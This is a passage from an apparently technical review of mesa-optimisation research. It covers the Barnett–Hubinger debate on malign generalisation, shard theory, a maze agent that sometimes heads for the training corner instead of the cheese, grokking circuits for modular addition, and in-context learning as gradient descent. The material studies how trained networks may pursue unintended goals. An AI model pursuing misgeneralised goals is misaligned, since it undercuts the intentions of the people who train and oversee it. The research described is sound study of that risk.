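Barnett pressed the point in *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020) by imagining a lunar lander that trained only on red landing pads and follows three rules, one each for red ground to the left, to the right and directly below. It would steer competently into a red crater. A more capable agent could have the same structure with far more elaborate rules, some of which might run searches as subroutines, and the fault could still lie in how it chooses between the rules. Hubinger answered that this is optimisation with an objective that changes from case to case, and that a simple list of cases would be easy to read. He also thought, tentatively, that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk would need search. Barnett objected that if any list of rules counts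 as an objective, one could just as well say that a calculator maximises the probability of its own outputs. Barnett has the stronger argument about the definition, because the lander neither generates candidates nor scores them. But his example doesn't answer Hubinger's main point, because three rules for a lander are no evidence that rules alone could run a company or design a machine.

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, develops the idea of many heuristics into an account of values. A shard is an influence on decisions that past rewards have shaped and that is active only in some contexts. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), gives the example of someone who feels rewarded when a friend smiles. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend, and over time this creates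 an influence towards friendship. On this view, a trained agent would have many such influences and no single objective. The theory doesn't rule out search, since some shards may become sophisticated enough to plan. The forum post *Value Formation* describes a toy model in which a bundle of heuristics gradually turns into a mesa-optimiser. Shards lack a precise definition, though, so it is hard to say what one would look like in a network's activations.

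Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) came closest to a test in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, which analysed one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in a five-by-five region at the top right of the maze. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner. Using three distances, such as the distance from the cheese to the fork where the two routes split, they could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped to predict the outcome even when the number of steps was held fixed, which suggests that the agent pursues the cheese when it looks close.

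They also found 11 channels, or grids of activations, that tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activations in these channels with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Changing a single activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent towards a different part of the maze. The network therefore represents at least one goal and uses it, and which goal it pursues depends on context, as shard theory predicts. However, an optimiser that weighed closeness to the cheese against closeness to the corner could behave in much the same way, and these experiments didn't test whether the network compares possible routes.

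## From 2022: modular addition, a network explained down to its weights

The maze experiments identified activations that affect one kind of decision, but didn't explain how the network computes its output from beginning to end. Researchers have come much closer to such an explanation with networks that do modular addition. Adding two numbers modulo 12 means keeping the remainder after dividing their sum by 12, so 10 + 3 gives 1, as on a clock. Small networks can learn such sums perfectly. These networks became a standard test case because they sometimes learn the general rule long after memorising every training example.

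### Late generalisation

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in gaps in tables similar to multiplication tables. One table was for division modulo 97, and another was for combining permutations of five objects by carrying out one after the other. They gave each number or permutation its own arbitrary symbol, so a network could learn about it only from the equations that contained it.

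In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the division table. Its accuracy on that half was almost perfect in under 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and was nearly perfect only after close to a million. At 10,000 steps, the network still seemed able only to memorise. Power and colleagues named this late, sudden generalisation grokking.

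The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. When the permutation networks were trained on 25 to 30% of the table, removing one more percentage point of the table from the training data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose almost together. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other interventions, although the division run above didn't use it. On some tables, the networks failed to generalise at all. For $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, they memorised up to 95% of the table and still failed on the rest within 100,000 steps.

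### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113. It took two numbers and an equals sign as input and gave a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, with weight decay. It soon memorised these, and after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) it could also add the other pairs.

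The learned algorithm represents numbers as positions on a circle. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Counting up from 0 to 113 goes round the circle exactly $k$ times, so angles wrap around in the same way as remainders do, and adding two angles adds the numbers modulo 113. The network works with the sines and cosines of the angles, in four steps:

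1. The embedding, a table with one list of activations for each number, supplies the cosine and sine of each number's angle, for a few frequencies.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum of the two angles, $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$, using identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\,\cos y - \sin x\,\sin y$$
$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x\,\cos y + \cos x\,\sin y$$

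3. For each possible answer $c$, the output weights compute

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

4. The network adds up these values over its frequencies. The sum is largest when $c$ is the right answer, because every cosine is then 1.

The third step needs only fixed weights, because $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are constants for each answer $c$. The second step is harder, because it must multiply a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. Attention can do this, since it multiplies shares of attention by values. In two of the four heads, the share of attention that went to $a$ rather than $b$ was a wave at a single frequency, and multiplying it by values with the same frequency gave the required products. The other two heads mainly amplified the embeddings.

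A smaller case shows why the network needs several frequencies. To compute 5 + 4 modulo 7, give each answer $c$ the score

$$\sum_{k=1}^{3} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(9-c)}{7}\right)$$

| Answer $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
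| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

The right answer, 2, leads by 3.5 when all three frequencies contribute, but by only 0.38 with $k=1$ alone. The wrong answers tie because this example uses every distinct frequency for 7. For any wrong answer, the cosines for $k = 0$ to 6 add up to zero. The first is 1 and the other six form three pairs of equal values, so the three cosines used here, one from each pair, add up to −0.5.

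With 113 possible answers, a single frequency separates them far less well. On any one frequency, the highest-scoring wrong answers would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. For $k=14$, these wrong answers are 8 away from the right one. Adding $k=35$ separates them from the right answer, because they score −0.990 on that frequency. Answers 16 away still score 0.994 and 0.961 on these two frequencies, but they score −0.65 on $k=52$. Nanda and colleagues' network used these three frequencies together with 41 and 42, out of 56 distinct ones.

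### Testing the explanation

Nanda and colleagues inferred the algorithm from the network's weights and activations using the Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. Only six frequencies were noticeable in the embedding, and later parts of the network used five of them. The weights that turn neuron activations into answer scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, the neuron activations closely matched the sines and cosines of $w_k(a+b)$. A weighted sum of five cosines, as in the fourth step, accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores.

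They then changed the network to see whether the explanation held up:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions of neuron activity | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the answer scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

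Guessing at random would give a loss of about 4.73, so the network does worse than chance without the ten directions. Removing everything outside the proposed algorithm slightly improved the network, which suggests that the rest was noise. This evidence is much stronger than there usually is for circuits in language models, but it is not quite complete, because the formulas for the neurons are approximations and the replacement test left the other 79 neurons as they were.

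Four more networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, used the same algorithm with different sets of three or four frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31.

### What happens during the delay

Knowing the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could go back and look for it earlier in training. They defined two progress measures. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five final frequencies remain in the answer scores, so it falls as the general algorithm develops. The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed and everything else stays. It is low if the network relies on memorisation and high if it relies on the general algorithm. Training then divides into three phases:

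| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

For 8,000 epochs, the network's answers hardly changed while it gradually replaced memorisation with a trigonometric algorithm. This general algorithm was largely in place before test accuracy rose, but remnants of the memorised solution still caused errors on new pairs. Accuracy improved suddenly when weight decay removed those remnants. This counts against Beren Millidge's earlier suggestion that training wanders at random among solutions that fit the data until it happens to reach one that generalises.

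But both measures require knowing the final frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues could not use them to predict when a network would grok. They found that grokking requires limited data. Networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised immediately, and those trained on 10 or 20% didn't generalise within 40,000 epochs. A network learning to add five-digit numbers showed no delay if it got new examples at every step, but it grokked when it had to reuse the same 700 examples.

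### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that a similar network can solve the same task with a different algorithm. They called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the clock. They trained a transformer to add modulo 59 with its attention fixed to weight the two numbers equally, so it could not use attention to multiply. It still learned to add perfectly, and its embeddings still formed circles.

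This network uses what they called the pizza algorithm. It finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle, which lies inside the circle rather than on its edge. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 all add up to 4 modulo 12, and their midpoints all lie on the line between 2 o'clock and 8 o'clock. Every other answer has a line of its own, so the network can add by finding the nearest line, or equivalently the slice of the pizza that contains the midpoint. In symbols, the midpoint is

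$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

This contains only half the required angle, and the sign of the first factor can flip the point to the other side of the centre. Taking absolute values solves both problems, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is approximately $\cos 2t$. Absolute values are easy for a network that replaces negative numbers with zero, since $|x| = \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$. The resulting score is

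$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The first factor, which the clock's score lacks, makes the pizza algorithm unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre. On a clock face, 5 and 11 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exactly opposite pairs, but it has many that are nearly opposite. The network compensates by using several circles. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the one-circle scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

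Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that mixed ordinary and fixed attention in different proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, most of the networks that used circles switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. Wider networks needed a larger share to switch, probably because extra width helps the MLP more than attention. Some networks may combine the two algorithms.

Many other networks used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy, and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for circular embeddings. The embeddings of the rest formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out what those networks compute. Nanda and colleagues had found variants of their algorithm in every network they successfully trained with weight decay, so their set-up seems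 to have been less typical than it looked.

### A dispute about permutations

The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. A group is a set with a well-behaved rule for combining any two of its elements. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm for all finite groups. It uses a representation, which assigns each element $a$ a matrix $\rho(a)$ so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. The network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and scores each answer $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})$. If $c$ is right, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the clock is a special case.

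Chughtai and colleagues tested this on networks that combine the 120 permutations of five objects. The traces of only two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in one network's scores. Using these alone reduced its test loss by 70%. Networks that started from different random weights used different representations and learned them in a different order. They concluded that such networks share a general method, but that the details of one network can't be inferred from another's.

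Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same set-up but concluded that the network never multiplies matrices. They noticed that almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, which depended on simple facts about the permutations. Suppose the question is whether object 1 ends up in place 5 after two permutations. The first permutation moves object 1 to one of the five places, and the second moves the object in one of the five places to place 5. If those two places are the same, the answer is yes. A neuron can check this by adding two numbers, one from each permutation. The first number might be 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on the place, and the second is the opposite number for the same place, so they sum to zero only when the places match. Because the neuron replaces negative sums with zero, it misses about half of the mismatches,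 and a second neuron with reversed signs catches those. With five objects and five places there are 25 such questions, and their answers together identify the combined permutation.

Both teams backed their accounts with interventions, but the same intervention can support both accounts. Apart from a constant, any quantity that depends only on where one object goes is a combination of entries in one of the two representations that Chughtai and colleagues had found. Removing the part of the activations that belongs to this representation therefore makes the network fail under either account. An ablation test can show that a part of the activations matters, but several algorithms may use the same part. Stander and colleagues concluded, rather pessimistically, that it is very hard to be confident about an interpretation, even for a tiny network on a well-understood task.

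Later work has tried to unify these descriptions. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proposed another circuit and used it to construct proofs about the network's behaviour. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) describes this work as reconciling the matrix and permutation accounts. For addition alone, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for one abstract algorithm behind the different circuits. Whether two networks "learn the same algorithm" therefore depends partly on how abstractly the algorithm is described. The clock and the pizza both turn numbers into angles and favour the answer whose angle matches the sum, but their intermediate computations differ and they are weak on different inputs.

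### Why memorisation gives way

None of this explains why a network that already fits its training data should change at all. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, gave an answer based on weight decay. With weight decay, training minimises

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss, $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the norm of the weights and $\alpha$ is the strength of the decay. Once a network gets every training example right, it can still reduce $L$ by becoming more confident, which usually requires larger weights. The second term penalises larger weights. A circuit is efficient if it gives confident answers with small weights, so training can reduce the total by strengthening an efficient circuit and weakening an inefficient one, even if both fit the data perfectly.

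Grokking then requires a general circuit that is more efficient than memorisation but takes longer to learn. Varma and colleagues reproduced grokking in a simple simulation with two lookup tables, each with an adjustable strength, one correct everywhere and the other correct only on the training data. When they made the general table less efficient, the simulation never generalised, and when both tables could grow equally fast, it generalised without a delay.

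The theory also makes predictions about the amount of data. Each new example adds to what a memorising circuit has to store, whereas a circuit that does addition already gets the new example right. Memorisation should therefore become less efficient as the dataset grows, while the general circuit's efficiency stays the same. Below some critical size, memorisation should win. Varma and colleagues tested four predictions:

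- **Efficiency.** To isolate memorisation, they trained networks on random labels, as Zhang and colleagues had done in 2016. These networks needed larger weights for the same confidence as the dataset grew. Networks that used the general circuit did not.
- **Ungrokking.** They took networks that had generalised perfectly and continued training them on a small part of the same data. Below a certain size, test accuracy collapsed from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The networks saw no new examples, so new material can't have overwritten the old.
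- **No effect of decay strength.** The critical size depends only on which circuit is more efficient, so the strength of weight decay shouldn't change it. The curves for different strengths almost coincided.
- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, a network might settle on a mixture of the two circuits. Of 200 networks that trained on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, at least six ended with middling test accuracy after a delay. One reached 83%.

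The second and third results are impressive, because nobody had reported ungrokking before and the theory predicted its details. The fourth is weaker, because the theory allowed semi-grokking without requiring it, and Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the partial cases would have generalised fully with more training. One of Nanda and colleagues' observations also fits awkwardly with the third prediction. Their networks never learned to add modulo 53 with the usual weight decay, but they did with five times as much. Perhaps the runs with weaker decay were too short.

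A bigger problem is that networks can grok without weight decay, as in Power and colleagues' best-known run. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, and suggest that something else in gradient descent adds to the effect of weight decay in pushing networks towards the general circuit. They also leave open why the general circuit is slower to learn.

In 2024, Kumar and colleagues attributed the delay to a shift from lazy to rich training. In their account, which doesn't rely on weight decay, the network first fits the examples with nearly fixed features and only later learns better ones. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, though the effect was weaker there and needed an unusual set-up. Varma and colleagues explain that the network started with very large weights, so it memorised quickly and regularisation took a long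 time to shrink the weights.

### Does symmetry fix the solution?

Efficiency may explain why a network stops relying on memorisation, but not why the solution it finds has this form. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, argue that the symmetries of the task determine the form. Addition gives the same result however the numbers are ordered or grouped. They argue that a network with both symmetries must arrange the numbers in a closed loop. In their account, the network first memorises, then generalises as it acquires the symmetries. Weight decay finally brings it into a tidy geometric arrangement.

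They measured how much a network's predictions differed between inputs that should give the same answer by symmetry, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3. Across 20 runs per task, networks below a certain level of disagreement reliably had perfect test accuracy. This is limited evidence that the symmetries help cause generalisation, because any network that answers every question correctly necessarily respects them. Their other finding, that networks generalise sooner when training encourages the symmetries, is stronger evidence.

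Hwang and Park also trained a network without weight decay, and it learned modular addition perfectly. They take this as evidence against Nanda and colleagues' view that weight decay drives the circuit's formation. But Hwang and Park trained on 80% of the pairs, and Nanda and colleagues on 30%. The general rule may be easy to learn from that much data even without weight decay, so the two results don't really conflict. Weight decay probably matters most when data are scarce.

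Jeong and colleagues offered a sharper test in November 2026. They used a group's structure to calculate, before training, which low-dimensional subspace the network's embeddings should end up in. For permutations of five objects, this subspace has 16 of the full space's 120 dimensions. They hypothesise that the network spends the delay searching for this subspace.

Without intervention, their networks memorised the training data within 390 steps and generalised after a median of 64,050 steps. When they confined the embeddings to the predicted subspace, the median fell to 150. Networks that started in the subspace but were then trained without this constraint generalised after 240 to 270 steps. They also started networks at various distances from the subspace and fitted a curve to the delays in generalisation. From this curve they predicted a median of 63,158 steps for the networks without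 intervention, 1.4% below the observed median.

Next they tried to prevent generalisation by confining the embeddings to subspaces in which certain permutations are indistinguishable. If each permutation is indistinguishable from 59 others, for instance, a network can get at most one combination in 60 right, however long it trains. Accuracy stopped at the limits they had calculated.

These predictions succeeded, which makes it hard to explain the delay as only the time weight decay needs to act. But this doesn't refute Varma and colleagues, because it might explain why the general circuit is slow to learn, which their theory does not. Symmetry also doesn't determine everything. For permutations of five objects, Jeong and colleagues' calculation leaves two equally small candidates. For addition modulo 113, it leaves 56, because each of the 56 frequencies is enough to distinguish all the numbers,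 and larger combinations are also possible. Which frequencies a network uses still depends on its random starting weights. And a clock network and a pizza network can have the same embeddings, so knowing the subspace doesn't tell us which algorithm the network will run on it.

### What makes this task easy to explain

Researchers can check any proposed explanation against all 12,769 inputs. They also already had the right mathematics, because the Fourier transform is the natural tool for anything that repeats in a cycle. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that other operations modulo a prime are harder to analyse exactly, because not all of them have a known algorithm of this kind. It also notes that a progress measure that works for addition can fail for multiplication. For most of what a language model does, there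 is no exact rule to compare the network with.

The same trigonometry appears in at least one very different network. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) used pictures of letters to stand for numbers and trained a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, to draw the letter for the sum. The model encoded the letters as waves and combined them using the trigonometric addition identities. But the task was still modular addition, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether the mechanism is relevant to anything else.

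The competition between memorisation and a single general rule may also be special to such tasks. Varma and colleagues point out that a realistic network needs many circuits, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, which probably differ widely in efficiency and in how fast they develop. Its performance would then improve in many small steps rather than one jump. Even on other exact tasks, the order of events can differ. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) reports a circuit of only 10 parameters in a network with 18,240 connections that computes shortest paths in graphs. Training had apparently pruned a larger circuit down to this one long after the network generalised, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' network the cleanup and the rise in test accuracy happened at the same time.

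He and colleagues trained their network on graphs with at most six nodes, and it also worked on graphs with up to 200. Modular addition offers no comparable test, because every number appears in training and only the pairs in the test are new. This leaves no out-of-distribution inputs on which two learned rules could disagree. Perfect versions of the clock and pizza algorithms agree on every possible input, unlike the two bracket rules. Explaining how a network adds modulo 113 therefore doesn't help to predict what a network will do when its training data leave the intended rule ambiguous.

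This result is also little evidence about whether training produces optimisers. The network scores all 113 possible answers and picks the highest, but every classifier does this. It has already computed the angle of the sum before it scores them, so it doesn't need to try alternatives.

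## From 2022: in-context learning as gradient descent

Unlike a network that always computes addition modulo 113, a language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, although its weights stay fixed. Late in 2022, two papers proposed that a transformer does this by training a small model as it runs. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) suggested that the small model is encoded in the network's activations and that the layers fit it to the examples. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) claimed more specifically that each attention layer carries out a step of gradient descent, and called such transformers mesa-optimisers. If this more specific claim is right, training by gradient descent can produce networks that run gradient descent themselves.

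### One attention layer, one gradient step

Suppose the input contains examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and then a query $x_q$ whose label is missing. The small model is a line through the origin, $y = wx$, and its squared error on the examples and the slope of that error are

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \nabla L(w) = \sum_i (w x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

If $w$ starts at 0, one gradient step of size $\eta$ gives $w_1 = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction for the query is then

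$$w_1 x_q = \eta \sum_i y_i\, x_i\, x_q$$

Linear attention is ordinary attention without the softmax, so it multiplies each value directly by the match between key and query. Let each token hold both the input and the label of one example. Choose the layer's weights so that the key is $x_i$, the value is $\eta y_i$ and the query is $x_q$. The layer's output is

$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\, q) = \sum_i \eta\, y_i\, x_i\, x_q$$

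which is the same expression. If the inputs are lists of numbers, the products $x_i x_q$ become dot products and nothing else changes.

For example, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) lie on a line with slope 2. With a step size of 0.1, one step of gradient descent moves the estimated slope from 0 to 0.1 × (2·1 + 4·2) = 1, which gives a prediction of 3 for the input 3. Attention computes the same prediction as 0.1 × (2·1·3 + 4·2·3) = 3, without computing the slope separately.

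A second layer can take a second step because the first one also updates the labels of the examples. It subtracts what the new slope already explains, leaving 2 − 1 = 1 and 4 − 2 = 2. The second layer applies the same operation to these remainders and adds 0.1 × (1·1·3 + 2·2·3) = 1.5 to the prediction. With these numbers, each step halves the remaining error:

| Steps | Slope | Unexplained part of the two labels | Prediction for input 3 |
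|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2, 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5, 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25, 0.5 | 5.25 |

### What training finds

The construction shows that suitable weights exist. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that whether training finds them is a separate question. To test this, Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on an endless supply of random regression tasks, each with ten examples, and with ten input numbers per example. Every task had a new linear function, so the layer could not succeed by memorising functions.

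The trained layer made almost the same predictions as one gradient step with the best step size. After a simple rescaling, its weights matched the construction, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. When the test tasks had larger inputs or steeper functions than those in training, the layer's error grew in the same way as gradient descent's. Von Oswald and colleagues also applied the layer repeatedly, which they had not done in training. With a little damping, it kept reducing the error as repeated gradient steps would.

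This is unusually good evidence because it covers weights, behaviour and unfamiliar inputs. But a single linear attention layer can't do much besides take a gradient step. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for data of this kind, no setting of the layer's weights performs better than one gradient step.

Deeper networks, which have more freedom, did better than the construction. A network with five linear attention layers outperformed five steps of ordinary gradient descent. Its behaviour matched a variant that von Oswald and colleagues called GD++, which also shrinks the inputs at each step along the directions in which they vary most. The researchers had to tune two numbers per layer to get this match. Averaging the trained network's weights with those of the construction now increased the loss.

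Akyürek and colleagues worked with complete transformers, including softmax attention and MLPs. On tasks with eight input numbers, a 16-layer network made almost the same predictions as least squares, which gives the exact minimum of the squared error. One-layer networks came closest to a single gradient step, although the fit was poor. Networks with two to four layers behaved more like ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, and those with at least eight layers matched least squares.

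They also trained probes on the activations. In a network for four-dimensional tasks, the sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$, which appears in the gradient step above, became readable around layer 7, and the best-fitting weights around layer 12. A program for linear regression would compute them in this order, though the probes don't show that the network uses either quantity.

### From regression to predicting a sequence

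These networks had no choice but to learn from examples, because their training consisted of nothing else. A language model only learns to predict the next token. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, therefore trained transformers to predict the next element of artificial sequences. In the simplest kind, each element $s_t$ is a list of numbers, and the next element is $s_t$ multiplied by a hidden matrix, plus some noise. Every sequence has a new random matrix, so the network has to estimate it from the elements so far. One way is to treat each pair of neighbours as a training example and minimise

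$$L_t(\Phi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

where $\Phi$ is the current estimate of the hidden matrix.

The attention construction needs each example's input and label at the same position, but here they arrive at separate positions. Early layers brought them together by copying the previous element into the current position. The first layer attended to the current and previous positions, and a probe could recover the previous element almost perfectly from that layer's output. The induction circuit starts with the same copying step. In harder sequences, where each element revealed only part of the underlying state, the first layer gathered several earlier elements, as the theory predicts.

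Later layers behaved like steps of an optimiser. As sequences grew longer, the error of transformers with three and seven layers fell almost exactly as it did for three and seven steps of a theoretical optimiser related to GD++. The agreement is more convincing because von Oswald and colleagues had tuned this optimiser to predict well rather than to imitate the networks. They also replaced softmax layers with linear ones, one at a time. When the elements had many dimensions, this made little difference except in the first layer. This result counts against the idea that these networks mainly look up the most similar earlier element, as an induction head does, because such a lookup requires the sharp selection that softmax provides.

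The evidence about how the deep networks optimise is weaker than the evidence about how well they do it. In a six-layer network with linear attention, the researchers could reduce each head's 3,200 parameters to 16 with almost no loss, but they found the resulting formula difficult to relate to their theoretical optimiser.

### The mesa-layer and MesaNet

If several attention layers approximate least squares, one layer that solves the problem at once should be able to replace them. The 2023 paper introduced such a layer, the mesa-layer. At each position it multiplies the query by

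$$\hat\Phi_t = \arg\min_\Phi\ \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t} \lVert v_{t'} - \Phi k_{t'}\rVert^2 + \frac{\lVert\Phi\rVert^2}{2\lambda}$$

so that keys serve as inputs and values as labels, and $\lambda$ controls a penalty on large weights. For the two pairs above, the slope is 10/(5 + 1/λ). If 1/λ is 0.1, the slope is 1.96 and the prediction for the input 3 is 5.88, compared with 3 after one gradient step. A single mesa-layer outperformed six layers of linear attention. The best network overall had only two attention layers, a softmax layer to bring neighbours together and then a mesa-layer.

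This version was impractical for large models because it had to process a sequence one element at a time during training and became numerically unstable if it gradually forgot old elements. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) solved both problems with the conjugate gradient method, which solves linear equations by repeatedly improving an approximate solution and can handle many positions in parallel. The layer can stop once its answer is accurate enough, so it can use more computation on some sequences than on others.

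Language models using MesaNet, with 140 million, 440 million and a billion parameters, predicted held-out text better than transformers of the same size and overall design, and better than recurrent alternatives such as Mamba2 and DeltaNet. A transformer keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens, whereas MesaNet compresses them into a memory whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text. However, MesaNet was worse than a transformer at recalling information from the input, and it needs more arithmetic than the other recurrent networks.

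MesaNet is good evidence that solving a least-squares problem inside a network helps to predict real text. Its designers built the solver in, so it is not evidence that ordinary transformers learn to solve such problems. Training only determines the keys and the values that the solver has to predict from them.

### A faster method than gradient descent

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that deep transformers improve too quickly for gradient descent. They compare them with an iterative form of Newton's method, which takes the curvature of the loss into account. It keeps an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S = \sum_i x_i^2$ (a matrix if the inputs are lists of numbers) and improves it by

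$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k \sum_i x_i y_i$$

For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), $S$ is 5 and the last sum is 10. Starting from $M_0 = 0.1$, Newton's method gives slopes of 1, 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992. It squares the fraction of error that remains at each iteration, whereas gradient descent halves the error. Gradient descent would therefore need seven steps to get from 1 to 1.992, compared with three for Newton's method, and the gap grows quickly with further iterations.

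Fu and colleagues trained a standard softmax transformer on regression tasks, then retrained its final readout for every layer to see what the network would predict at that depth. Each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations, and some layers made as much as hundreds of gradient descent steps. Gradient descent is also slow when inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, but such inputs hardly affected the transformers.

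These results rule out one plain gradient step per layer in such networks. They are less of a problem for von Oswald and colleagues, whose deep networks had already outperformed plain gradient descent and whose theoretical optimiser also approximates an inverse matrix layer by layer. Fu and colleagues note that later work found a variant of gradient descent that can match the speed of Newton's method by approximating the inverse implicitly. The two groups therefore largely agree that deep transformers correct for curvature, and much of their remaining disagreement is about what to call the algorithm. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* that transformers can also approximate second-order methods for logistic regression, a standard classification method, but this again shows only that suitable weights exist.

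### Bayesian inference

Another account describes in-context learning as Bayesian inference. The network starts with a prior, which says how likely each possible function is, and uses the examples to update it. If the slopes come from a normal distribution around zero with variance $\tau^2$, and the labels contain noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the best prediction uses

$$w = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

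With equal variances, the formula gives a slope of 10/6, or about 1.67, for the two example pairs, because it allows for the possibility that some of the apparent trend might be noise. Akyürek and colleagues varied the amount of noise and the spread of the functions in training. For every combination they tried, the network's predictions were closest to those of this formula with the correct ratio of variances.

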